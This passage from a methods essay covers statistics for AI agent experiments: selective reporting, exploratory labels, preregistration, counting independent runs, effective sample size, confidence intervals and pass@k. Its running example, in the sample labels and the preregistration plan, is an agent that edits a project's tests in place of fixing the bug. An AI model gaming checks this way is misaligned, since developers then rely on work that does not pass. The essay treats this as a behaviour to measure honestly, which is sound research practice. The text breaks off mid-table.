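If results were random draws from the reasonable analyses, 5 percent of them would have an m-value below 0.05.

To estimate the shares, they applied the method to a study in which 42 research teams with known views on immigration had used the same survey data to test whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. They gave the data and the question to agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6. The prompt favoured immigration in 20 runs, opposed it in 20 and was neutral in 20. Each run had ten rounds, and in each round the agent fitted ten statistical models and looked at the results before fitting more. The scaffold logged every model. A different AI model then rejected analyses with major errors, leaving 4,392 of about 6,000. The whole collection cost about $100.

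The remaining analyses ranged from a strongly negative effect to a clearly positive one, and 71 percent were negative. Relative to these analyses, 13.5 percent of the 897 human analyses had an m-value below 0.05, and 1.8 percent had one below 0.01. Among the statistically significant human analyses, 40 percent had an m-value below 0.05. Significant results tend to be extreme anyway, so it is fairer to compare that 40 percent with the agents' own significant analyses, of which 16.7 percent had an m-value below 0.05.

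Miao and colleagues consider this excess consistent with substantial selective reporting. That is plausible, but there are other possible explanations. The comparison set contains every analysis that passed the review, including many that the agents tried and didn't choose to report, and even an honest researcher doesn't choose which model to report at random. About a fifth of the human analyses used methods that the agents never tried. The experimenters also decided which seven kinds of choice the agents would vary. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) contrasts this with an experiment that gave agents freer instructions, in which about a third of the recorded choices fell outside a fixed list. A small m-value therefore means that a result is unusual among these analyses, but the analysis behind it may still be the right one.

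A team with a dozen agent runs can do a simpler version by hand. It can score the same logs under each scoring rule it would have accepted and report all the scores, since the results can depend on the rule.

### Three labels

Exploratory findings do harm mainly when reports present them as something else. Three labels cover most cases. The sample wording below describes an agent that sometimes edits a project's tests instead of fixing the bug.

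| Label | Sample wording |
|---|---|
| Seen once | "In one run, the agent edited the tests instead of fixing the bug. We started three runs: a dry run, one that we discarded after a network failure, and this one. We had planned to stop after one complete run. We were not looking for this behaviour." |
| Seen in k of n runs, noticed afterwards | "The agent edited the tests in 4 of 12 complete runs. We noticed this in the first log and then checked the others. We started 14 runs, including a dry run and one discarded after a network failure. We had fixed the number of complete runs beforehand, but not this question." |
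| Predicted, then seen in new runs | "On 3 March we predicted that the agent would edit the tests in at least 4 of 20 new runs. It did so in 7. We had fixed the prompt, the scaffold version, the definition of an edit and the number of runs. We started 20 runs and discarded none." |

Each sample label gives the number of attempts, the stopping rule and what the team fixed beforehand. The number of attempts must include dry runs and discarded runs. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether the team moved failures into those categories. Simmons and colleagues recommend the word "only", as in "we tried only these two prompts", because it turns a vague description into a statement that could be false.

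One observation is enough to show that a behaviour can occur, whether or not anyone predicted it. Labelling a finding as exploratory matters more for claims about rates, comparisons and causes. In the sample of 12 runs, the first log was certain to count as an example of the behaviour, because it gave the team the idea. The other 11 logs are better evidence of the rate, and 3 of them show the behaviour.

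A prediction also needs a threshold specific enough that the results could contradict it. Predicting that the agent will "sometimes" edit the tests is too vague. Predicting that it will edit them in at least 4 of 20 runs is specific enough. The chance of that result would be only 1.6 percent if the agent's true rate were 5 percent, and 94 percent if the true rate were one in three.

When new runs are too expensive, a team can set some of its logs aside for testing predictions. Nosek and colleagues suggest exploring one part of a dataset and writing down the predictions before opening the rest. With 20 independent runs, a team could explore ten logs and test its predictions on the other ten, though this leaves a smaller sample for each step.

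Such a check can overturn work that looks finished. Meiklejohn, a systems researcher, had an autonomous agent do the research for a tool that recognises songs during concerts by the band Goose. The agent produced two notebooks with clean code and persuasive charts. Meiklejohn discarded both, one after its central claim failed on held-out data. The tool later ran on a concert held after its development. It named the right song at some point in 10 of 12 performances, missed the other two, and wrongly switched songs three times. The record is incomplete, so Meiklejohn doesn't present these numbers as an accuracy score.

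On forums such as LessWrong, authors often open a post with a note on how seriously to take it, such as "Epistemic status: exploratory, fairly confident, based on a weekend of experiments." The word "exploratory" is an honest warning, but the note describes the author's confidence rather than how the evidence came about. Readers still don't know how many runs the author did, when the author stopped, or whether the main idea came before the runs. The note also covers the whole post, although some claims may have much stronger support than others. The author could supply some of this information in one more line, such as "11 runs, 2 discarded, idea formed after run 6".

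### A short dated plan

Preregistration means recording the questions, methods and analysis before collecting the data, usually in a public registry. For a small agent study, the plan can fit on half a page:

> **Plan, 3 March.** We predict that the agent will edit existing tests in at least 4 of 20 complete runs. Fewer than 4 will count against the prediction. A script will compare the test files before and after each run, and any change to an existing test will count as an edit. We will use the attached prompt word for word, with the exact model version, scaffold version and settings. We will not look at the results before the last run ends. We will exclude only runs that the model's provider interrupts, replace them, and report how many there were and what they showed. We have already seen 12 complete runs with this prompt, and the agent edited existing tests in 4 of them. We have also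 seen one run with each of two earlier prompts.

In a study of ability, the success check defines what counts as solving the task. The last line follows Vaccaro's template, where researchers report the history of pilot tests. Without that history, a team could try fifteen prompts and register only the one that worked. The date should come from a source the team can't edit, such as a public registry.

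Much of this already exists in the files that start a run. Nosek and colleagues advise laboratories that run many quick experiments to treat all first attempts as exploratory. When an attempt turns up something interesting, its design and analysis script become the plan for repeating the experiment.

A report can say when an experiment departed from its plan. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) committed in advance to a plan that specified a hypothesis, 20 paired runs, three models and a rule for deciding the result, and that labelled one variant as exploratory. The first experiment used a different version of the agent and a different measure from those in the plan. It found no effect, which the paper reports as a null result for that narrower setup rather than as a test of the original hypothesis. A second experiment followed the plan. Without the plan, the paper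 could easily have presented the first experiment as the intended one.

### Ritual and discovery

One objection is that labels and plans become a ritual, as has already happened in psychology. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) quote an article that cited their 2011 paper to justify a small sample, arguing that an "unnecessarily large sample" could have produced a false positive. But a large sample fixed in advance does not raise the rate of false positives, and the 2011 paper called for at least 20 observations per condition unless cost prevented it.

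Authors could misuse "exploratory" in the same way, attaching it to a weak result and then drawing a strong conclusion. The numbers that accompany the label make this harder, especially if the team releases every log, because readers can then count the runs. The label also has to appear wherever the claim does, including the abstract. None of this stops someone willing to lie, but a plan makes departures from it visible. Nosek and colleagues cite a sample of preregistered studies in which 40 percent of the published papers left out at least one experimental condition. Readers could discover these omissions only because the plans existed.

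*The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* objects on more technical grounds that preregistration is not necessary for valid statistical inference. This is true, and the replay method for coding agents, for instance, corrects for selection after the fact. But such corrections need a selection process that someone can model or repeat, and most teams can't replay their own decisions. Nosek and colleagues also concede that the evidence that preregistration makes findings more reproducible is mostly correlational. The argument for preregistration rests mainly on the logic of testing.

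A plan doesn't forbid unexpected discoveries, though other critics worry that it stifles them, since many interesting facts about agents came from someone noticing something odd in a log. Wagenmakers, Dutilh and Sarafoglou (2018), in *The Creativity-Verification Cycle in Psychological Science*, describe creativity and verification as successive stages that make each other more effective. *The preregistration revolution needs to distinguish between predictions and analyses* distinguishes registering a prediction, which clarifies where a hypothesis came from, from registering an analysis plan, which clarifies how the evidence was produced. A team with no idea what an agent will do can still choose the prompt, the success check and the number of runs in advance, then read the logs freely.

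Planning takes work. *A survey on how preregistration affects the research workflow* (Sarafoglou, Kovacs and colleagues, 2022) found mostly positive views among 355 researchers, but its subtitle is "better science but more work". Since 299 of the respondents had already used preregistration, the survey probably overstates its popularity. For agent studies, writing a half-page plan adds little to the work of a run that costs $1,000. The new runs cost more, and some teams won't be able to afford them. Those teams can publish their findings labelled "seen once" and attach the plan for the test they could not run, so that another group can carry it out.

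## Counting the independent runs

A result such as "4 of 12 runs" is informative only if the 12 runs were independent, meaning that no run's outcome influenced another's. Agent experiments also produce hundreds of messages, sessions and grades, which are easy to mistake for independent observations. The number of independent observations behind a claim, n, is often much smaller.

The number of independent runs, n, is the number of runs that the team started afresh and that could each have come out differently without affecting the others. Carlini's compiler project, for instance, has n = 1 despite its nearly 2,000 sessions, because only the project as a whole started afresh.

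Five miscounts are especially common:

| What the team has | Tempting n | Actual n | What the larger number can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 messages from one chain | 40 | 1 | A description of how that chain went |
| 8 agents that share a workspace in one run | 8 | 1 | A description of how that group worked |
| 30 sessions that inherit a memory file | 30 | 1 | A history of how the agent's behaviour changed |
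| 1 output that a model grades 10 times | 10 | 1 | An estimate of how consistent the grader is |
| 500 tasks, each attempted once | 500 | 500 for the average over such tasks, 1 for any single task | An average success rate |

Suppose that in the third of 30 sessions, an agent writes in its memory file that the tests don't work on this machine. If the next 27 sessions skip the tests because of that note, the agent has made one mistake, not 27. To get independent sessions, the team has to restore the same memory file before each one. Ten sessions run this way give n = 10 for a claim about agents that start with that file. For a claim about agents that build up their own memory, n is still 1, because the file was built up only once.

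Agents that work side by side can influence one another in the same way. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) had eight copies of a model spend 30 rounds discussing how to divide a budget. Before and after, the copies answered a short, unrelated personality questionnaire. Summed over five traits, their answers shifted about 0.9 points more than those of copies that had received the same briefings but never talked. The team counted each group of eight as one run, so it compared 8 runs with 5 rather than 64 agents with 40.

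About three quarters of the extra shift also appeared in copies that wrote the same amount alone, and the remaining difference could be chance. A shift in the average doesn't prove that agents in the same run came to resemble each other, since each could have drifted separately. But the design is still the reason to count runs rather than agents, because agents that read each other's messages can affect each other. A team that wants to count agents separately has to show that this didn't happen.

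A long simulation counts as one run, however many rounds it has. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026), three models talk for 200 rounds, and the analysis averages over three separate runs per condition, so n is 3 per condition rather than 600. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) repeats a 30-day simulation of an internet forum 30 times, because early chance events can influence everything that follows. It compares these simulations with 30 separate periods from the real forum Voat, which are probably less independent than the simulations because they all belong to one site's history.

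Even runs that start separately may have something in common. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) reports 468 runs that used only three random seeds. Each seed fixed the agents' starting opinions and some of the networks connecting them. The paper therefore warns that its tests "show consistency across this grid, not generalization".

Grading the same output repeatedly reduces the noise from an unreliable grader, but it doesn't measure how much the agent's outputs vary between runs. If a model grades one report ten times and always gives it about 7 out of 10, the agent's next report may still deserve a 3.

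*Unsatz* (2026), a test of scientific discovery, ran nine agents once on each of 80 tasks. When four of the agents got two more attempts, their overall percentages changed little, but their results on single tasks varied a lot. For the two leading agents, which repeated 20 of the tasks, the variance between attempts at the same task averaged 0.125. The average would be the same if half of the tasks were coin flips between pass and fail (a variance of 0.25) and the rest had certain outcomes.

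### Pseudoreplication

Ecologists call this problem pseudoreplication, a name Hurlbert (1984) gave it in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*. It means testing statistically for a treatment effect when nobody repeated the treatment, or when the repeats were not independent. In one of Hurlbert's examples, a researcher wants to know whether leaves rot at different speeds at two depths in a lake, and puts eight bags of leaves at a single spot at each depth. A significant difference would show only that the two spots differ, since two spots at the same depth might have differed just as much.

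Taking more samples from the same two places makes a false finding more likely. Hurlbert imagines a field with 52 beetles per square metre in one half and 50 in the other. A researcher sprays one half with a herbicide that has no effect on beetles, then samples both halves and tests for a difference. With 3 samples per half, the test gives a false positive 6 percent of the time. With 300, it does so 88 percent of the time, because it can now detect the small difference that existed before the spraying. If the researcher instead sprays many small plots chosen at random, the rate stays at 5 percent however many plots there are.

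A team might test each of two prompts in one chain and compare 300 messages from each. Two chains with the same prompt would also differ, and with enough messages that difference would be statistically significant, so a significant result doesn't show that the prompt had an effect. Running five chains per prompt solves the problem only if the team compares chains rather than pooled messages. Pooling discards the evidence of how much chains with the same prompt differ, a mistake that Hurlbert calls sacrificial pseudoreplication.

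Hurlbert found pseudoreplication in 48 percent of the ecological field experiments that used statistical tests. Some experiments, such as those on a whole lake, are hard to repeat. Hurlbert calls the lack of repeats "neither surprising nor bad", but objects to statistical tests that give the tentative conclusions of such experiments "an unmerited veneer of rigor".

Hurlbert also warns about shared equipment. If four aquariums depend on one pump, a pump failure affects all four. Agent runs that use the same server or the same account can fail together too, so a report should mention what the runs shared.

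### How much a chain is worth

Counting chains is the safe choice, but it can be too strict when a claim is about messages. Suppose a team wants to know what share of an agent's messages contain a false statement. Forty messages from one chain provide more information than one message, but less than forty messages from forty chains. The more alike the messages within a chain are, the less information each additional message adds.

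The intraclass correlation, r, measures this likeness. It is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between groups, which in this case are chains:

r = variance between groups / (variance between groups + variance within groups)

If r is 0, two messages from the same chain are no more alike than two from different chains. If r is 1, all the messages in a chain give the same result, so reading more than one adds no information.

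The average of N independent observations has a variance of σ²/N, where σ² is the variance of a single observation. If the observations come in groups of m, each is also correlated with the m − 1 others in its group, which multiplies the variance of the average by 1 + (m − 1)r. The average is therefore only as precise as one from a smaller number of independent observations, the effective sample size:

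effective sample size = N / (1 + (m − 1)r)

For example, five chains of 40 messages give 200 messages. If r is 0.5, the effective sample size is 200 / (1 + 39 × 0.5) = 200 / 20.5, or about 10. If 30 percent of the messages contain a false statement, treating all 200 as independent gives a standard error of 3.2 percentage points. The correct standard error is about 14.7 percentage points.

Making the chains longer hardly helps. With 80 messages per chain, the effective sample size rises only from 9.8 to 9.9, and it can never exceed 10, because each chain counts as at most 1/r independent observations, however long it is. Using ten chains of 40 messages would double the effective sample size. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) finds the same ceiling for teams of agents that talk to each other, provided that the correlation between their answers does not fall as the team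 grows.

The effective sample size of 10 applies only to the average over messages. Claims about whole chains, such as "the agent finished the project in three of five chains", still have n = 5, as do claims about how much chains vary.

Five chains are also too few to estimate r well. The effective sample size would be 23 if the true r were 0.2, but only 6 if it were 0.8. A simpler method is to calculate one average per chain and treat the five averages as the data. Hurlbert recommends this for field experiments because more elaborate analyses are no better at detecting an effect and are easier to get wrong.

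### What researchers have measured

The groups can also be tasks, with repeated attempts at a task in place of messages in a chain. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reports the correlation r for several models on two sets of questions: GAIA, which tests reasoning and tool use at three levels of difficulty, and FRAMES, which requires facts from several documents. Most models attempted each question 64 times. The correlation ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA and from 0.50 to 0.74 on FRAMES.

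OpenAI's GPT-4o, for instance, made 3,392 attempts at the 53 easiest GAIA questions. With r at 0.561, the effective sample size is only about 93. Mustahsan and colleagues report a success rate of 22.7 percent, plus or minus 8.7 points, which is about the margin that 93 independent attempts would give. Another formula in their paper treats every attempt as independent and would have given a margin of 1.4 points.

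The wide margin is correct for a claim about questions like these. For a claim about only these 53 questions, the margin falls to about 0.9 points, because differences between questions no longer add uncertainty. A report should state which claim it is making. For the broader claim, adding new tasks reduces the margin more than repeating the same ones. Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that when results vary much more between tasks than between attempts at the same task, four attempts at each of 100 tasks give a standard error 68 percent lower than 40 attempts at each of ten.

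Estimating r takes many attempts. For GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA questions, the estimate was 0.43 after two attempts per question and 0.30 after 64. Mustahsan and colleagues consider the estimate stable after 8 to 16 attempts on the two easier levels and about 32 on the hardest. A team with only three runs can't measure r reliably, but it can show how its conclusion changes for plausible values of r.

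Mustahsan and colleagues also use r to measure an agent's consistency, and advise trusting an improvement in accuracy only if r improves too. This is risky because r also depends on how much the tasks differ in difficulty. A dependable agent that solves every task 90 percent of the time has an r of 0. On the hardest GAIA questions, r was 0.30 for GPT-4o and 0.63 for GPT-5, which they describe as better consistency. But their figures imply that the variance between attempts at the same question was also higher for GPT-5, at about 0.09 compared with 0.04 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's attempts varied less because it failed almost every question.

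Many error bars assume that an agent passes a task with probability p, independently on each attempt. The number of passes in m attempts would then have a mean of mp and a variance of mp(1 − p). *Benchmarks as Random Variables* (Buran and Čadek, 2026) tested this model on a mathematics contest and a benchmark of tool use, estimating p from the agent's ability and the task's difficulty. The results varied more than the model predicts, and the usual methods substantially understated the uncertainty, although the ranking of the agents hardly changed. Results on *HoF-Bench* (2026), a test of finding known security flaws, show the same pattern.

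This extra variation can arise even if no attempt influenced another, because an agent may be unusually good at some tasks and bad at others in ways that general ability and task difficulty don't capture. Either way, repeating the same tasks yields less information about the agent's ability than the number of attempts suggests.

*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) tested 432 configurations of an agent, running each one five times on each of four scientific tasks. The configurations differed in the model, the time limit, the information in the prompt and two other settings. In 42 percent of cases, a configuration finished a task in some runs but not in others.

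The paper uses r for the reliability of a single run, the share of the variance in scores that reflects real differences between configurations. Pooled over three of the tasks, r was 0.39 for all finished runs and 0.46 for those that scored clearly better than a trivial answer. So more than half of the variance came from differences between repeated runs of the same configuration. Averaging k runs raises the reliability to kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). Reaching 0.8, a common standard, takes 6.2 runs when r is 0.39 and 4.7 when it is 0.46. The paper's advice to use "about five" runs fits the estimate of 4.7. On single tasks, the number needed ranged from 4.4 to 9.6 when all finished runs were included.

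Unfinished runs have no score, which can distort a ranking. Suppose configuration A finishes all five of its runs with an average score of 0.6, and B finishes three of five with an average of 0.7. B ranks higher, perhaps only because its worst runs ran out of time. If unfinished runs count as zero, B's average drops to 0.42 and A ranks higher. A report should give both the score and the completion rate, with n = 3 for B's score and n = 5 for its completion rate.

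Wiedmann and colleagues found a case of this when their smallest model appeared to do worse with more time. The drop disappeared when they compared only configurations with at least three finished runs at every time limit, so part of it came from weak runs that finished only when given more time. Their main ranking, in which information in the prompt mattered most, held in at least 99 percent of the datasets they made by resampling the runs. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation for the ranking, but resampling can't fill in the missing scores.

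### 234,302 records and one investigator

In *Persistent AI Agents in Academic Research*, Alzahrani (2026), a medical researcher, describes working with an agent that keeps its memory between sessions. Alzahrani also designed the system and analysed the data. The May 2026 version covers 115 days and 75,671 records of the agent's activity, and the December version covers 306 days and 234,302 records. Both versions study only one researcher, so n = 1 for any claim about what such agents do for researchers.

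The May version's main finding was that the system had expanded the investigator's capacity. But the study had no period without the agent for comparison, and it did not count abandoned work. Three times as many records could not fix either problem. The December version claims only that the system supported sustained work. It says that estimating the time saved would require linking the records to individually assessed pieces of work.

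In May, responses tended to be longer when the model reused more stored context, with a correlation of 0.47. Hundreds of responses made that figure look precise, but they all came from one system during one month. Over the full period, the correlation fell to 0.23. Some responses shared an identifier, and when Alzahrani counted them separately, the later months had 12,098 responses instead of 3,999 and a correlation near zero.

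Such a study is still useful as a description of that system. The agent was active on 280 of 306 dates. About 90 percent of the recorded tokens were reused context, and that share stayed high under both ways of counting responses. Alzahrani gives several versions of figures that depend on a definition. For example, the system was active for 1,679 hours if pauses of up to 30 minutes count as activity, and for 2,674 hours if the limit is an hour.

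The next study could support a stronger claim about this one investigator by following Alzahrani's own suggestions, which are to list each intended piece of work before starting it, record the human time spent, and have someone else decide whether the result is acceptable. To add a comparison, the investigator could do a randomly chosen subset of the listed work without the agent. The study could then count each piece of work as one unit, as long as the agent's memory did not carry over from one to the next. A claim about researchers in general would require more researchers.

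## Showing the distribution

When an experiment has only a few independent runs, readers learn more from the individual results than from the usual average, with or without an error bar.

*SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 106 office tasks in real web applications for accounting, personnel records and similar work. In one task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to process an employee's grievance across several applications. A program then inspected the applications and awarded up to 28 points. Three runs, all starting from the same data, earned 0, 6 and 19 points, or 0.000, 0.214 and 0.679 of the total. Readers who saw only the mean, 0.298, would probably think the agent usually gets through about a third of the work, and would not learn that one run earned nothing and another earned most of the points.

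On a second task, an expense claim, three models had three runs each and GPT-5.4 had one:

| Model | Scores | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.80, 0.70, 0.10 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.10, 0.10, 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.30 | one run only |

Gemini's mean and GPT-5.4's only score are both 0.30, but no Gemini run scored close to that. Shi and colleagues suggest that Doubao's identical scores reflect a deterministic failure. Three runs are too few to show that, because a different score could still occur in as many as 63 percent of runs (the upper bound for an event that has not occurred in three). Shi and colleagues also chose both tasks to illustrate large variation, so they don't show how much runs typically differ.

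### When a report needs a distribution

One documented run is enough to show that a behavior can occur. Claims about rates, typical performance, reliability, comparisons or causes need several runs, and the report must show how the results are distributed.

How to show the spread depends on the number of independent runs:

| Independent runs | What to show | What to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The result and a description of the run | Averages, error bars and words like "typically" |
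| 2 to about 10 | Every result | Quantiles, and charts that show only the mean |
| More than about 10 | A plot with one dot per run, the median and quartiles, and an interval | A mean on its own |

Reporting a single run to several decimal places can mislead readers. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which one configuration led another by 0.054 on a family of tasks. The scoring code printed three decimals, but nobody had repeated the runs, and a single task contributed an advantage of 0.300. Printing the scores task by task would have shown readers how much of the lead depended on that one task.

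The full list of scores from two to ten runs fits in a sentence, such as "the five runs scored 29, 32, 30, 33 and 31 percent". Readers can calculate any summary they like from the list, which they couldn't do if the report gave only the mean. The results should appear in the order the runs took place, because a steady rise or fall may mean that something in the setup changed.

With more runs, a plot is easier to read than a list. It should show individual runs, since very different sets of results can have the same mean. If ten runs score 0.1 and ten score 0.8, the mean is 0.45, the same as for twenty runs that all score about 0.45. The quartiles, below which a quarter and three quarters of the results lie, give readers a sense of the ordinary range. Estimating more extreme quantiles takes many more runs. For example, twenty runs have a 36 percent chance of including none from the worst 5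 percent of possible results.

Ten is a rough boundary, and a list of fifteen is also fine. Pass/fail results don't need a list, because the count gives everything except the order. "6 of 10" is better than "60 percent", which could also come from 3 of 5 or 300 of 500.

### Intervals for scores

Suppose three runs of a benchmark score 29.5, 31.0 and 32.5 percent. The mean is 31.0 and the standard deviation, s, is 1.5 points. The standard error of the mean is

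standard error = s / √n = 1.5 / √3 = 0.87

The standard deviation describes how much single runs vary, so it stays about the same as a team adds runs. The standard error estimates how far the mean of these three runs is likely to be from the mean of very many runs, so it shrinks as n grows. A report could describe the same data as "31.0 ± 1.5" (standard deviation) or "31.0 ± 0.9" (standard error), and readers can't tell which it used unless it labels the figure.

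Neither is a 95 percent interval. For a small number of runs with roughly normal scores, the standard choice is the t interval:

mean ± t × s / √n

The multiplier t depends on the number of runs: it is 12.7 for two runs, 4.30 for three, 2.78 for five and 2.26 for ten, and it approaches 1.96 as n grows. For the three runs above, the interval is 31.0 ± 3.7, or 27.3 to 34.7 percent. The multiplier is so large because three runs give a poor estimate of the standard deviation. If the three results happened to lie close together, a smaller multiplier would give far too narrow an interval. Many people use 1.96 whatever the sample size. Here that would give ± 1.7, and such intervals from three runs contain the true mean only 81 percent of the time.

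It is often reasonable to assume that scores on a whole benchmark are normally distributed, because each score averages many tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues tested this assumption on their twelve sets of ten runs and found a significant departure from normality in only one set. However, a test on ten values detects only large departures.

On a single task, the assumption can fail badly. For Sonnet's three attempts at the grievance task, the t interval is 0.30 ± 0.86, or −0.56 to 1.16, which includes every possible score and many impossible ones. The three scores are more informative, so a report should print them.

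Sometimes it is best to report no interval. In *ORAgentBench*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 107 planning problems, such as routing vehicles and scheduling staff. They ran one configuration, DeepSeek V4 Pro in the Claude Code scaffold, three times. The paper reports the standard deviations as descriptive estimates and states that these are not confidence intervals. The largest was 6.5 percentage points, for the pass rate on easy tasks, which averaged 39.6 percent. A 95 percent t interval for that mean would be about ±16 points, so readers who mistook the standard deviation for a 95 percent margin would be far too confident.

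These standard deviations may be too small even as a description of the spread between runs. Two of the three runs came from one job, and Li and colleagues picked the third because it was closest to the results in their main table. Choosing a run this way tends to reduce the apparent spread.

The lowest and highest results also form an interval, and this one doesn't require normal scores. The true median is the value that half of all possible runs would exceed, so each run has a 50 percent chance of landing above it. The range of n independent runs misses the median only if all n runs land on the same side. For a continuous score, the chance that the range contains the median is therefore

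1 − 2 × (1/2)^n

The chance that the true median score lies between the lowest and highest observed scores is 50 percent for two independent runs, 75 percent for three, 94 percent for five and 97 percent for six. A team with six runs can therefore report its lowest and highest scores as a 97 percent confidence interval for the median, without assuming anything about the shape of the distribution. With three runs, it can report them as only a 75 percent interval.

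The rule isn't useful for pass/fail results, whose median is only a pass or a fail, and it applies to the mean only if the distribution is roughly symmetric. The range also predicts the next run poorly. After three runs, the fourth has a 50 percent chance of falling outside their range, because it has a one-in-four chance of being the highest of the four and the same chance of being the lowest.

The bootstrap is popular because it seems to need no assumptions. A program draws n results at random from the n observed, allowing repeats, and averages them. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95 percent of the averages forms the confidence interval.

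With very few runs, this procedure is misleading. With three results, 1 draw in 27, or 3.7 percent, consists entirely of the lowest result. That is more than the 2.5 percent the interval leaves out at each end, so the interval starts at the lowest result and, by the same reasoning, ends at the highest. A "95 percent" bootstrap interval from three different results is therefore their range, here 29.5 to 32.5. For symmetric scores, such a range contains the true mean 75 percent of the time. Taking more draws doesn't help, since they all come from the same three results.

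### Intervals for counts

The usual interval for a success rate comes from the normal approximation. If p̂ is the share of n runs that succeeded, the interval is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂) / n)

This formula fails most obviously when all the runs agree. If three of three runs succeed, p̂ is 1, the square root is 0, and the interval goes from 100 percent to 100 percent, which wrongly implies that three successes are enough to show the agent never fails.

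The Wilson interval avoids this by not relying on the observed rate to calculate the spread. It includes every true rate p for which the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard deviations of p, using the standard deviation that p itself implies. With z = 1.96, the result is

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The exact interval, also called Clopper-Pearson, is the one used earlier for one and three successes. Standard statistical software calculates both intervals. The three methods compare as follows, in percent:

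| Successes | Normal approximation | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 100 to 100 | 44 to 100 | 29 to 100 |
| 6 of 10 | 30 to 90 | 31 to 83 | 26 to 88 |
| 9 of 10 | 71 to 109 | 60 to 98 | 55 to 100 |
| 10 of 10 | 100 to 100 | 72 to 100 | 69 to 100 |

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) measured how often such intervals contain the true success rate. (CLT stands for the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation for large samples.) They simulated evaluations with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, drawing the true rate uniformly from 0 to 100 percent. Even with 100 questions, the 95 percent normal interval contained the true rate only 92.5 percent of the time.

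The failure is much worse with three questions. Under the same assumptions, all three results agree half of the time, which produces an interval with zero width that misses the true rate. A nominal 95 percent interval therefore contains the true rate only about half of the time. The bootstrap has the same defect, since resampling three successes always gives three successes.

The exact interval contains the true rate at least 95 percent of the time, whatever that rate is, but it is usually wider than necessary. The Wilson interval contains the true rate close to 95 percent of the time on average, but can do so less often for particular rates. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all rates as equally likely. For three successes in three runs, the Bayesian interval is 40 to 99 percent.

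The Wilson interval is a good default. The exact interval is better when overconfidence would be harmful, for instance in a claim about how rarely an agent deletes data. The choice matters for very small samples, as the first row of the table shows, so researchers should state which one they used.

All of these intervals assume that the runs are independent, and none corrects for a wrong n, so a team with grouped data needs to use the effective sample size or one average per group. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, the Wilson and exact intervals were also too narrow when the questions came in related groups.

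### pass@k and pass^k

An agent that sometimes fails may still be useful to someone who can try again. Pass@k measures this as the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For a job that must go right every time, even an agent that usually succeeds may be unsuitable, so the relevant measure is pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed.

Suppose a team ran a task m times and c of the runs succeeded. It can estimate both measures by considering every way of picking k of the m runs. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a,

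pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

Suppose an agent succeeds in 6 of 10 runs, and k = 3. There are 120 ways to pick three of the ten runs. Four of them contain only failures, so pass@3 is 1 − 4/120, or 0.97. Twenty contain only successes, so pass^3 is 20/120, or 0.17. A report could describe the same ten runs with a pass@3 of 97 percent, a success rate of 60 percent or a pass^3 of 17 percent.

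The counting formulas are correct on average. Using the observed rate directly, which gives 1 − 0.4³ = 0.94 for pass@3 and 0.6³ = 0.22 for pass^3, underestimates pass@k and overestimates pass^k on average, because 0.6 is itself an uncertain estimate. Even the counting formulas are imprecise after ten runs. The Wilson interval for 6 of 10 is 31 to 83 percent, which corresponds to a pass^3 of 3 to 58 percent.

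Both measures also need a large enough m. With three runs, a team can estimate pass@3 only as 0 or 1 for each task and can't use these formulas for pass@5.

For a benchmark, the team calculates the measure for each task and then averages over tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues did this for DeepSWE-preview in the R2E-Gym scaffold. The agent solved an average of 34.4 percent of tasks per attempt. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9 percent of tasks at least once but only 15.5 percent all five times. Across their twelve configurations, allowing five attempts raised the score by up to 24.9 points.

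A best-of-k result means little unless the report states k. In *ORAgentBench*, DeepSeek V4 Pro passed 27.1 percent of the 107 tasks on average. It passed 43.9 percent at least once in three runs and 13.1 percent all three times. The top agent in the comparison, which used GPT-5.4, passed 35.5 percent in its single run. If Li and colleagues had listed DeepSeek's best-of-three result beside the other agents' single-run results without a label, DeepSeek would have appeared to lead by 8 points.

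A report also needs to define pass@k, because researchers use the name in different ways. In *SaaS-Bench*, pass@3 is the best partial score from three attempts at each task, averaged across tasks, rather than the chance of completing a task. It was about 8 points higher than pass@1 for the four models tested.

Pass@k describes what a user can get only if there is a way to identify the successful attempt. A programmer with a good test suite can let an agent try five times and keep the version that passes. Someone who asks for five market analyses may have no way to tell which one is right, so pass@1 is the better guide for them. Pass^k matters when an agent repeats a job and nobody checks the results.

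### A steady average with unsteady tasks

Repeated runs can have nearly the same overall score and still differ on many individual tasks. *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 16 scenarios, each with a neutral and a rude simulated user, for 32 combinations. Its quality index is the mean of six scores. Five come from a language model that judges the log, and the sixth is the share of combinations that pass automatic checks, such as the project's tests.

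They ran one agent, based on the model GLM-5.1, five times. The index averaged 67.28 out of 100, with a standard deviation of only 0.94. The automatic checks gave a less reassuring picture:

| Runs passed, out of 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
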